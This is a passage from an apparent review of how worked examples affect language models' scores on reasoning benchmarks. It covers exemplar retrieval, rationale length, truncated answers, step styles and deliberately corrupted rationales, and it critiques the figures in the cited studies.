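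Embedding models respond mostly to topic and phrasing, while the method of solution can depend on a single symbol. In *MathNet*, a collection of olympiad problems, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) give the example of *x*² + *y*² = 1, which retrieval systems often rank as closer to *x* + *y* = 1 than to √(*a*² + *b*²) = 1, although the last equation has the same solutions with the variables renamed. Problems can also share a solution idea but hardly any wording, as in two that experts paired for this reason. A Chinese problem asks for a proof that a product of 2,014 consecutive integers greater than 1 never equals a product of 4,028 such integers. In a Russian one, Alireza multiplies a billion consecutive numbers, Matin multiplies two million, and the task is to prove that their results differ.

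Huang and colleagues measured the damage such a mismatch can do. Besides the lightly rewritten problems described earlier, they made 279 "hard" versions, in which a small edit makes the original method fail. One original problem asks when ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² equals 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. Its solution treats even and odd *n* separately. The hard version replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, so the solver has to consider remainders after division by 3 instead of whether *n* is even or odd.

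When given the original problem as the exemplar, large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the hard problems they had failed zero-shot. But they also failed many they had solved before, and for most models the net gain was under 5%. A retrieval system would nearly always choose this exemplar. When Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 originals by their embeddings, the mean reciprocal rank of the matching original was 0.986 for the hard problems, where 1 means it always ranked first. It was 0.995 for the lightly rewritten problems, so the ranking is almost useless for telling whether the old method still works.

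Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether choosing exemplars similar to the test question helps when the prompt contains many of them. For each test question, they ranked the training questions by embedding similarity and built one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. They averaged the results of five models. Similar exemplars consistently gave higher scores on BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, similar exemplars gave lower scores than dissimilar or unselected ones.

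The difference makes sense because two customers who phrase a message alike probably want the same thing, so the same label fits both messages. Two geometry problems can both show right triangles and ask for a length, yet need different theorems. In an example from the paper, the test question is about a triangle with legs of 60 and 80 and a perpendicular drawn to its longest side, which calls for areas or similar triangles. The retrieved exemplar uses the fixed proportions of a right triangle with a 60° angle, which don't apply to the test triangle.

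This result may not carry over to one-shot prompts. Chung and colleagues used up to 128 exemplars, and a set of close matches may be redundant or contain conflicting methods, which can't happen with a single exemplar. Liu and colleagues' one-shot figures suggest that similarity makes little difference on average rather than doing harm.

Wen and colleagues ran a true one-shot test on seven recent models, most of them reasoning models. Each model tried 35 olympiad problems zero-shot, then with a solved problem retrieved by embeddings, and then with one that an expert had paired with the test question. Human graders gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 84.8%, 89.5% and 97.3% in these three conditions, respectively. GPT-5 scored 76.8%, 75.2% and 86.6%. Gemini 3 Pro did best with the retrieved problem, at 92.9%, and worst with the expert's, at 87.5%.

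Wen and colleagues conclude that a worked example helps most when it shares the structure of the test question, but their data support this only weakly. Averaged over the seven models, the human-graded scores are 61.9% zero-shot, 66.5% with the retrieved problem and 67.3% with the expert's choice, which is less than a point better than retrieval. When language models did the grading, the averages were 62.2%, 60.5% and 65.4%, so the retrieved problem appeared to lower scores. With 35 problems, the standard errors for single models reach 8.5 points. The expert also paired problems by their solutions, which requires knowing how to solve both, and no retrieval rule has that knowledge on a new benchmark.

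### Correctness and usefulness

A correct exemplar can still lower the score. Qiu and colleagues define an exemplar's utility as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. For a one-shot prompt, this equals the one-shot accuracy minus the zero-shot accuracy. Unlike correctness, utility depends on the model and the test questions as well as the exemplar.

Their experiment with math word problems put 16 exemplars in each prompt and added irrelevant numbers to the exemplars' questions. For instance, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 also gave the marbles' weight. The rationales and answers were unchanged and still correct. The table shows accuracy in percent for three Llama-2 models, averaged over ten runs.

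| Model | Simple, original | Simple, all 16 edited | Complex, original | Complex, all 16 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.0 | 69.6 | 50.5 | 28.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.4 | 78.9 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.5 | 67.1 | 53.4 | 55.9 |

The smallest model lost 22 points on the complex problems, while the other two lost nothing. Model size alone doesn't explain these differences, because on the simple problems the largest model lost 6 points and the middle one gained slightly. All three models also date from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

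On the logic puzzles described in the previous section, the harm grew with difficulty. Editing all eight exemplars left Llama-3.1-8B's score on easy puzzles unchanged at about 80% but lowered its score on medium ones by 4.8 points. On hard puzzles, its score fell just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%, so a set of entirely correct examples was slightly worse than none. Most of the other models stayed above their zero-shot scores.

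Whether an edit hurts also depends on the test questions. In a third experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 short example sentences labelled positive or negative, with no written reasoning. Replacing these examples with negated versions ("I can't say that this film is wonderful"), correctly relabelled, lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 100% to 56.9%. The same change raised its accuracy on test sentences negated in the same way from 48.0% to 88.7%. The irrelevant sentence about peaches had similar but much weaker effects in both directions in a one-shot prompt.

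Conversely, an incorrect exemplar can be useful. Chung and colleagues had models write their own solutions to the exemplars' problems and kept only the solutions with wrong answers. With 16 such exemplars, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% on geometry, against 23.6% with the benchmark's correct solutions. Qwen2.5-14B gained less, from 58.4% to 61.1%. Chung and colleagues argue that a model follows its own way of reasoning more easily. But its own solutions may also keep its answers in a format the scoring program can read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

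They also report that a model's own solutions consistently work better than those of a stronger model, but one of their tables contradicts this. With 16 exemplars on number theory, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% using a stronger model's solutions and 83.6% using its own. It scored higher with its own solutions only at 64 exemplars, so the advantage may not extend to a prompt with one.

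## Choosing the length of the worked solution

Once an evaluator has picked a problem, its solution can still take two lines or twenty. Studies of this choice use "length" for four different things:

- the number of steps in the rationale
- the number of tokens in the rationale
- the difficulty of the problem, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions
- the length of the output that the model writes after reading the exemplar

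Solution length and problem difficulty are only loosely related. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.32 between the length of a mathematics problem's reference solution and how often models failed on the problem. A solution's length also depends on how much its writer chose to include.

### Varying length alone

To change only the length, an evaluator has to keep the problem and rewrite its solution. Here is the Elsa exemplar's rationale at three lengths, with slashes marking new lines.

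| Steps | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Two | Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. / Elsa and Anna have 5 + 7 = 12 apples together. |
| Four | Elsa has 5 apples. / Anna has 2 more, so she has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. / To find the total, add Elsa's apples to Anna's. / Elsa and Anna have 5 + 7 = 12 apples together. |
| Eight | Elsa has 5 apples. / Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. / So Anna's number is Elsa's number plus 2. / That is 5 + 2 = 7. / So Anna has 7 apples. / The total is Elsa's apples plus Anna's apples. / That is 5 + 7 = 12. / So Elsa and Anna have 12 apples together. |

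All three versions have the same question, two sums and answer sentence. But the eight-step version has 54 words and symbols and the two-step version has 19, so the number of tokens still increases with the number of steps. Two more versions can separate their effects. One prints the eight sentences on two lines, which keeps the words but removes most of the line breaks. The other pads the two-step version to the length of the eight-step version with sentences that contain no reasoning. If the padded version scores no better than the plain two-step version, extra tokens don't help by themselves.

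Comparing a two-step and an eight-step solution to one problem isn't enough to measure the effect of length, because any rewording can change the score a little. With ten problems, the evaluator subtracts the score obtained with the two-step solution from the score obtained with the eight-step solution for each problem. The mean of the ten differences estimates the effect of length, and their spread shows how certain that estimate is. None of the studies below does all of this.

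### Adding steps to the same problems

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued that longer rationales improve a model's reasoning even if they add no information. They had GPT-4 rewrite the rationales in few-shot prompts to include up to five extra steps: interpreting words in the question, rereading the question, restating the current state, checking the answer and writing an equation.

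The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The "automatic" exemplars come from Auto-CoT, which sorts the test questions into clusters, picks one question from each and has the model write the solutions. The zero-shot prompt was "Let's think step by step", and its longer version added "you must think more steps".

| Dataset | Hand-written | Lengthened | Automatic | Lengthened | Zero-shot | "More steps" |
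|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 70.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 76.1 |
| MultiArith | 93.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| AQuA | 55.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq | 92.1 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| SVAMP | 82.3 | 85.2 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 65.3 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Letter (joining last letters) | 75.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
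| Coin (tracking coin flips) | 92.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |

Most scores rose when the worked solution was lengthened, but the hand-written prompt lost 3 points on SingleEq. Jin and colleagues conclude that simple tasks need fewer steps. That doesn't explain why MultiArith, which was just as easy for the model, gained 3.5 points. They also write that accuracy improved on every dataset, although their table shows three drops. The scores for the longer solutions are probably too high, because they come from whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset.

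Jin and colleagues then shortened the rationales by having GPT-4 merge pairs of neighbouring sentences without losing information. Accuracy fell to roughly the zero-shot level, but they don't specify which zero-shot prompt they mean. On GSM8K, the model scored 64.1% when told to think step by step and 30.4% without that instruction. The fall for the hand-written prompt could therefore be less than one percentage point or more than 30.

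In a third experiment, Jin and colleagues put one wrong step into every exemplar. One rationale, for instance, had 10 + 8 = 48 instead of 10 + 38 = 48. Arithmetic scores hardly changed, but scores on logic tasks such as Coin fell more. They infer that the length of a rationale matters more than its accuracy. This test is too mild to show that, because the next sentence of the exemplar gives the correct sum.

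### Is length the cause?

Each added step also introduced a new kind of activity, so the longer prompts differed in content as well as length. A check, for example, can catch a mistake regardless of its length. Some additions also supplied information, such as a definition of "concatenate" in an exemplar about joining letters.

The zero-shot results also count against the claim. With no exemplar in the prompt, adding four or five words to the instruction raised the GSM8K score by 12 points. Across the eight datasets, the longer instruction raised scores by an average of 5.1 points, compared with 3.4 for lengthening the hand-written exemplars and 3.3 for lengthening the automatic ones. A longer exemplar may therefore help mostly by getting the model to write more, which an instruction can do without an exemplar. The few-shot prompts also repeated the new activities in several exemplars, so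 lengthening a single exemplar could raise scores by less.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the effect of length in models' own solutions. They sampled many solutions to each question from 25 models, then paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. For most of the reasoning models, the longer solutions to MATH-500 problems were no more accurate (a difference of −0.5 points), but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points. Some non-reasoning models gained on GSM8K, one Mistral model by 7.9 points. When only the longer solution was correct, its extra text was more likely to contain checks, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

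In another experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models written solutions to the test questions and padded the short ones with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padded solutions led to about the same accuracy as the short originals. Solutions of similar length with fuller reasoning led to accuracy 2 to 25 points higher.

These experiments changed the solution to the test question, not a worked example, so their evidence is indirect. Still, they make it unlikely that extra words help by themselves. Wording seems to matter somewhat. When Wang and Reid rewrote solutions more fully but kept the same operations and values, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points.

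Simple comparisons of output length can suggest instead that length does harm. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several sampled solutions was right more often than a random one. Wang and Reid attribute this to models writing more on attempts that are going badly. When they held the plan fixed, the negative effect of length disappeared.

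### Harder problems with longer solutions

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) got longer worked solutions by choosing different problems. They counted each line of a solution as a step and used the eight GSM8K training problems whose solutions had the most steps, nine on average. Wei and colleagues' hand-written examples averaged 3.4 steps, and randomly chosen training problems averaged 2.8. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 66.6% with the nine-step examples, 61.0% with the hand-written ones and 60.4% with the random ones.

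Their largest reported gain, 18 points on the MathQA dataset, overstates the effect of complexity. Replacing the hand-written exemplars with random ones from MathQA's training set already gained 11.2 points, so complexity accounts for the other 6.8.

Fu and colleagues also tried to separate steps from the amount of text, using 200 validation questions from each dataset.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MathQA |
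|---|---|---|
| Eight exemplars with many steps | 58.5% | 42.5% |
| More exemplars with fewer steps each, same total | 51.0% | 37.5% |
| Eight exemplars with more text but fewer steps | 57.0% | 31.0% |
| Eight exemplars with as many steps but less text per step | 51.0% | 30.5% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps per exemplar matters most, provided the steps aren't too short. The third row supports this on MathQA but hardly on GSM8K, where the difference is three questions out of 200 and the wordier exemplars had nearly as many steps (7.4 each). In the last row, accuracy fell by 7.5 and 12 points even though the number of steps stayed the same, so the text within each step matters too. Fu and colleagues changed the length by selecting different problems, so the problems' difficulty may have changed too.

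A long exemplar may also suit some test questions better than others, but Fu and colleagues contradict themselves on which ones. They write in the text that complex exemplars helped most on questions with few steps, but in a figure caption they write that simple exemplars did better on such questions in GSM8K.

Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, compared Wei and colleagues' short exemplars with nine-step ones on GSM8K. The nine-step exemplars did better on complex questions and worse on simple ones, and a mixture of lengths did better than long exemplars alone. A one-shot prompt can't mix lengths, so its score will depend partly on how many test questions need about as many steps as its exemplar has.

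### Terse exemplars

If the rationale is very short, the model may copy its brevity and skip steps it needs. Renze and Guven (2024) tested this in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* with a single exemplar, which asks for the capital of the state where Johns Hopkins University is. The verbose rationale works from the university to Baltimore, then Maryland, then Annapolis, and restates the conclusion, while the concise one takes two sentences.

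On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, the concise prompt made GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's responses about half as long. GPT-4's accuracy didn't change significantly. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69% on the two mathematics benchmarks and 2.95% overall. The 27.69% is probably a relative drop, since losing 27.69 percentage points on a fifth of the questions would lower the overall score by about 5.5 points unless other subjects improved. The concise prompt also included the instruction "Be concise", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the worked example.

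Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, went further by rewriting Wei and colleagues' exemplars as brief notes and telling the model to use at most five words per step. For a question about how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and now has 12, the entire rationale is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8." On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 95.8% to 91.4%, while their output shrank from about 200 tokens to about 40. Both models' error rates roughly doubled, although Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the drafts match or surpass ordinary chains of thought. Four small models lost between 8 and 27 points. The drafts did improve both large models' scores on questions about sports.

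The terse style also worked better with exemplars than with the instruction alone. With the instruction alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% and used 74 tokens per answer. Adding exemplars raised its score by 26 points and cut its answers to about half that length.

Other instructions to be brief have lowered scores less. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 92.8% on GSM8K with ordinary reasoning and 97.4% when told to write only numbers, using 76 tokens instead of 266. How the models shortened their reasoning affected their scores more than how much they shortened it. GPT-4o Mini fell from 94.6% to 92.0% when told to write only numbers, but to 72.8% when told to abbreviate words, even though its abbreviated answers were longer than its numbers-only ones.

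Shortening a rationale too much can hurt performance. *ThinkLog* (2026) tested worked examples for writing log statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing. Rationales of at most 100 tokens worked about as well as the originals, which averaged 328 tokens, but rationales of at most 50 tokens did clearly worse.

### Longer exemplars on newer models

Longer exemplars still have some benefit in newer base models. Yandex varied the length of the rationales in its few-shot prompts for MATH-500 and found that longer ones generally raised scores, though the effect varied by model. It describes the rationales only by their relative length, so the longer ones may also have contained more checking.

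On harder problems, a worked example can also make the output too short. Yandex found that worked examples could limit how long its models reasoned, so it used zero-shot prompts for the harder benchmarks. But shorter output isn't always worse. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, few-shot examples cut a 32-billion-parameter R1 model's reflections on its own work from 414 per problem to fewer than 3, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%.

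He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *To Think or Not to Think*. They sampled many answers from three Qwen3 models and compared accuracy at different output lengths. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the output was much shorter or longer. An exemplar that lengthens the output could therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, depending on how much each would have written without it.

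### Answers cut off by the token limit

A long exemplar can also lower the score without making the reasoning any worse, because it can lead the model to write longer solutions. Evaluators usually limit the number of output tokens, and the model stops at the limit even in the middle of a solution. If it hasn't yet written "The answer is", some extraction rules find no answer and the question scores 0. Others take the last number in the text, which in an unfinished solution is usually an intermediate result.

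In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) used a rule of that kind with a limit of 256 tokens. They trained a system to write short exemplars, and part of its reward depended on the model giving a correct answer within the limit. Some of the system's advantage over exemplars retrieved from a database may therefore come from avoiding cut-off answers rather than from better reasoning.

Shum and colleagues used the same limit in their experiments. If its steps are as long as Fu and colleagues', a nine-step rationale has about 670 characters, or very roughly 170 tokens. A model that imitates it has little room left when a question needs a longer explanation.

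If every cut-off answer counts as wrong, then

score = (1 − *t*) × *a*

where *t* is the share of answers that the limit cuts off and *a* is the accuracy on the rest. Suppose *a* is 90% with either of two exemplars, but the longer one raises *t* from 2% to 10%. The score falls from 88.2% to 81.0%, and a reader who sees only the scores would think that the longer exemplar had made the model reason worse.

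An evaluator should therefore record *t* for every exemplar and rerun the cut-off questions with a higher limit. Dropping those questions would bias the score upwards, because they tend to be harder. The exemplar also takes up space in the input. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), long reasoning exemplars for AIME problems averaged 6,142 tokens, and the longest had 13,813.

A higher limit won't always produce an answer. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) describes a letter-joining question that DeepSeek-R1 solved within a few hundred tokens. The model then rechecked its work for more than 5,000 tokens, and the connection timed out before it returned an answer.

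## Choosing how the steps are written

Two rationales of similar length can present the same solution in different styles. The Elsa problem is a good test case because two teams kept it and rewrote only its solution. Zhou and colleagues compared plain sentences with least-to-most prompting, in which the model lists smaller questions and then answers them in order. Shi and colleagues added a third style, a short Python program. Both teams used code-davinci-002.

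| Style | Solution in the exemplar | Words after the test question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Two sentences, each with a sum | None | The model's text |
| Least-to-most | Two questions (how many apples Anna has, how many they have together), then an answer to each | "Let's break down this problem:" | The model's text |
| Program | Code that stores Elsa's 5 apples, works out Anna's, adds the two and prints the total | "Let's solve the problem by a Python program:" | A Python interpreter that runs the model's code |

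These prompts differ in more than the exemplar. Two of them also put a cue after the test question, and a few words of instruction can change a score by themselves. The program style also leaves the arithmetic to the interpreter. When Wei and colleagues ran a calculator on the equations in code-davinci-002's written solutions, the model's GSM8K score with eight exemplars rose from 63.1% to 65.4%, so a program prompt probably gains about two points from accurate arithmetic rather than better reasoning.

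### Plain sentences and subquestions

On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 60.87% with the plain Elsa exemplar and 62.39% with the least-to-most one. The table breaks these scores down by the number of steps in the reference solution. The question counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Steps | Questions | Plain | Least-to-most | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 76.68% | 74.53% | −7 |
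| 3 | 370 | 67.29% | 68.91% | +6 |
| 4 | 298 | 59.39% | 59.73% | +1 |
| 5 or more | 325 | 39.07% | 45.23% | +20 |
| All | 1,319 | 60.87% | 62.39% | +20 |

(Zhou and colleagues give the plain score as 60.97% in their text and 60.88% in another table. The counts come to 803 correct answers, or 60.879%, so 60.97% is probably a misprint.)

The net gain of 20 questions is too small to rule out chance. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the standard error is about 16 questions. The gain on the longest problems is more convincing. It would be 2.5 standard errors if the two prompts differed in this way on a fifth of those 325 questions, and 1.9 if they differed on a third. This gain also fits the purpose of the method, which Zhou and colleagues designed for problems harder than the exemplar.

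Some of the gain may come from how the researchers collected the answers. In the least-to-most runs, they sent the model's solution back with the words "The answer is:" and took the reply as the final answer. They made no second request with the plain prompt. A solution that ended without a clear answer could therefore be marked correct in the least-to-most runs but not with the plain prompt.

Least-to-most prompting lost its advantage when Zhou and colleagues replaced the Elsa problem with problems from GSM8K's training set. It scored 68.01% with seven exemplars for splitting problems and four for solving them, while plain prompting with four exemplars scored 68.61%. Most test questions now needed no more steps than the exemplars. The style therefore seems to matter most when the exemplar is much easier than the test questions, which is common in one-shot tests with a simple, general example.

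Gains were larger on tasks that split into parts almost mechanically. When asked to join the last letters of 12 words, the model scored 31.8% with plain steps and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. With four words, the scores were 84.2% and 94.0%. Both prompts had two solved exemplars, but the least-to-most version sent a separate request for each stage of the list, so the model also responded more times. Giving the plain prompt eight exemplars raised its score on the 12-word lists only to 38.4%.

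On SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the chain-of-thought prompt scored 16.2% and the least-to-most prompt scored 99.7%. Both prompts contained the same 14 translation examples, but the least-to-most prompt also had eight examples of splitting commands.

The same style of steps can get different scores in different papers, even with the same model and dataset. On questions about football reports from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Zhou and colleagues report 59.56% for plain steps and 73.42% for least-to-most prompting, with several exemplars in each prompt. Shi and colleagues, who took their prompts from Zhou and colleagues' paper, report almost the same score for least-to-most prompting (73.4%), but their score for plain steps is 67.4%, nearly 8 points higher.

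### A tie on one benchmark and a gap on another

Shi and colleagues tested all three Elsa solutions on ordinary arithmetic questions and on questions with an irrelevant sentence. To make the second kind, they added sentences about, for example, someone's shoe size to 100 problems from GSM8K's training data. They then sampled 4,000 of the resulting 58,052 questions.

| Test questions | Plain | Least-to-most | Program |
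|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K development questions | 60.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| SVAMP | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| The 100 problems, unaltered | 95.0% | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| The same problems with an irrelevant sentence | 72.4% | 77.5% | 54.4% |

The best and worst styles are 23 points apart on the questions with irrelevant sentences, but an evaluator who tested only GSM8K and SVAMP would have concluded that the style makes no difference.

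The irrelevant sentences account for only about half of that gap. The program style was already 11 points behind least-to-most prompting on the 100 unaltered problems, and adding the sentences widened the gap by another 12. The original 11-point gap probably comes from the choice of problems, since the styles tied on the larger set. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their techniques could solve, and most of those techniques use steps written in words, which may have favoured problems that are easier to solve in words.

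The 4,000 questions also carry less information than 4,000 unrelated ones would, because they come from only 100 problems, so the 5.1-point lead of least-to-most over plain prompting is less certain than it looks. But a second model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, also did better with least-to-most prompting, scoring 76.3% compared with 68.4% for plain steps, a gain of 7.9 points. Changing the style therefore cut the difference between the two models from 4.0 points to 1.2. Shi and colleagues didn't report the program style for text-davinci-003.

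Much of the least-to-most lead came from sentences that mention someone connected to the problem. When the sentence was about someone like the main character's neighbour, code-davinci-002 scored 8.7 points higher with least-to-most prompting than with plain steps. When it was about an unrelated person, the lead was 1.6 points.

Subquestions can also introduce errors. In the problem about Maria's soap, the model's first subquestion was how much she spends every 10 months, though the 10 months refers to her neighbour's shampoo, and its final answer was $960 instead of $48. The program didn't use the 10 months, but it multiplied by the two months a bar lasts instead of dividing, and printed 192.

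The ranking also depends on how strictly an evaluator scores consistency. Shi and colleagues measured the share of the 100 problems that the model solved with every irrelevant sentence they tried. Code-davinci-002 solved 6% with plain steps, 18% with least-to-most prompting and 5% with programs. Text-davinci-003 solved 9% with plain steps and 5% with least-to-most prompting, although least-to-most prompting had the higher average accuracy.

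Taking a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised code-davinci-002's average scores for all three styles, to 88.1%, 93.4% and 74.6%. The best and worst styles were still about 19 points apart.

### Adding a distraction to the exemplar

The irrelevant sentence about peaches helped the other two styles as well as the plain one. The exemplar's solution never mentions the peaches, which shows the model that some facts can be left out.

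| Style | Distracting questions: original exemplar | With peaches | GSM8K development: original exemplar | With peaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.4% | 76.8% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 80.7% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| Program | 54.4% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 58.6% |

The program style gained the most, 7.8 points, while GSM8K scores rose or fell by about one or two points. An evaluator could therefore add the sentence, notice no effect on GSM8K, and still considerably change the result of a robustness test.

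For two of the styles, the instruction that permits the model to ignore irrelevant information worked about as well as an exemplar that demonstrates doing so. With the original exemplar, the instruction raised the plain score to 77.8% and the least-to-most score to 80.6%. It raised the program score only to 56.7%, so the demonstration was more effective for that style.

More exemplars didn't reliably make the model harder to distract. Shi and colleagues compared the plain Elsa prompt with Zhou and colleagues' best plain prompt, which has four exemplars with longer solutions. The four-exemplar prompt scored higher on GSM8K development questions (66.3% against 60.3%) but slightly lower on distracting questions that need more than two steps (69.4% against 70.8%). With the instruction added to both prompts, the gap on the distracting questions grew to 5.4 points (70.6% against 76.0%).

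Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model follows the longer examples too closely. But these questions come from only 40 of the 100 problems. The two prompts also differ in their problems, the length of their solutions and the number of exemplars, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Different writers

Two people will explain the same solution differently. Wei and colleagues tested rationales written by different co-authors on Google's LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters, and the table below gives the scores for each co-author's rationales. Every prompt contained several worked examples. Writer A also wrote a more concise set for the arithmetic problems. MAWPS is a collection of arithmetic word problems, and the sports questions ask whether a sentence about a player is plausible.

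| Rationales | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin flips | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Writer A | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| Writer B | 15.5% | 35.2% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| Writer C | 17.6% | 37.5% | 60.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Writer A, concise | 11.1% | 38.7% | 59.6% | – | – |

Wei and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't depend on a particular linguistic style. Every set of rationales beat the answer-only prompt, but their GSM8K scores span 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points that writer A's rationales added over that prompt. On coin flips, the scores for writer A's and writer C's rationales differ by 28 points.

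No writer's exemplars scored highest on every benchmark. Writer C's scored highest on GSM8K but lowest on coin flips, and the concise set scored lowest of the four on GSM8K but highest on SVAMP. Reordering writer C's coin-flip exemplars also changed the score a lot. The standard deviation over five random orders was 11.1 points, compared with 0.3 for writer A's.

In a preliminary experiment on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write rationales that worked, while a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

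Some styles removed the benefit on GSM8K. When the exemplars gave only an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%, slightly below the answer-only prompt. When they gave the full reasoning but put it after the answer, the score was 6.1%. The model generates text from left to right, so reasoning that follows an answer can't change that answer. But equations alone raised the score on the easier MAWPS problems from 43.2% to 50.1%. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to turn directly into an equation.

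### Which parts of a rationale matter

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed one feature of the rationales at a time. They ran their main tests on Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, with several exemplars in each prompt. In one exemplar, Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Change to the rationales | Accuracy |
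|---|---|
| None | 27.37% |
| Decimals in place of whole numbers | 28.20% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.70% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.39% |
| Unusual word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.22% |
| No equations | 21.46% |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.60% |
| No rationales, answers only | 10.11% |
| Equations only | 10.01% |

The exemplars' questions were changed to match the decimals and Greek letters, so those rationales were still valid. The wrong equations did test correctness, and they lowered the score by about 3 of the 17 points that the rationales had added. Replacing Shawn's toys with Teddy's cookies in the solution, but not in the question, lowered the score by nearly 11 points, even though all the arithmetic was correct.

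Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh infer that the steps mostly show the model what the task is rather than how to solve it. They draw the same conclusion with Hermann in a later study, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023).

The finding that errors do little harm doesn't hold for every task. On the sports questions, wrong facts in the rationales cut PaLM's accuracy from 93.67% to 46.02%, below the 71.08% it scored with no rationales and slightly below guessing. These rationales name the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then check whether they match. With the wrong sport in the exemplar, the check no longer leads to the stated answer. By contrast, a wrong sum in a word problem leaves the sentences around it intact, which may be enough for the model to recognize the method.

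### Invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested more serious errors than a wrong sum. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they rewrote whole rationales so that almost none of the reasoning was valid, but kept the correct final answer. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the question, to reach the correct answer of 39.

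They also shuffled the words or numbers of valid rationales, or replaced them with material unrelated to the question. They made each change to every exemplar in a few-shot prompt and tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions. The middle column below illustrates the same changes with the Elsa problem.

| Change | The Elsa rationale, changed in the same way | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
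| None | Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | Elsa has 5 − 2 = 3 more apples than Anna. Since 3 + 5 = 8, together they have 8 + 4 = 12. | 39.5% |
| Numbers shuffled | Anna has 5 + 7 = 12 apples. Together they have 2 + 5 = 7. | 35.8% |
| Unrelated words | Tom read 2 + 5 = 7 pages. The book has 5 + 7 = 12 chapters. | 32.8% |
| Unrelated numbers | Anna has 4 + 9 = 13 apples. Together they have 9 + 13 = 22. | 27.5% |
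| Words shuffled | Together they have 2 + 5 = 7 apples. Anna has 5 + 7 = 12. | 25.8% |
| Both shuffled | Together they have 5 + 7 = 12 apples. Anna has 2 + 5 = 7. | 23.1% |
| No rationale | (answer only) | 15.4% |
| Unrelated words and numbers | Tom read 4 + 9 = 13 pages. The book has 9 + 13 = 22 chapters. | 11.0% |

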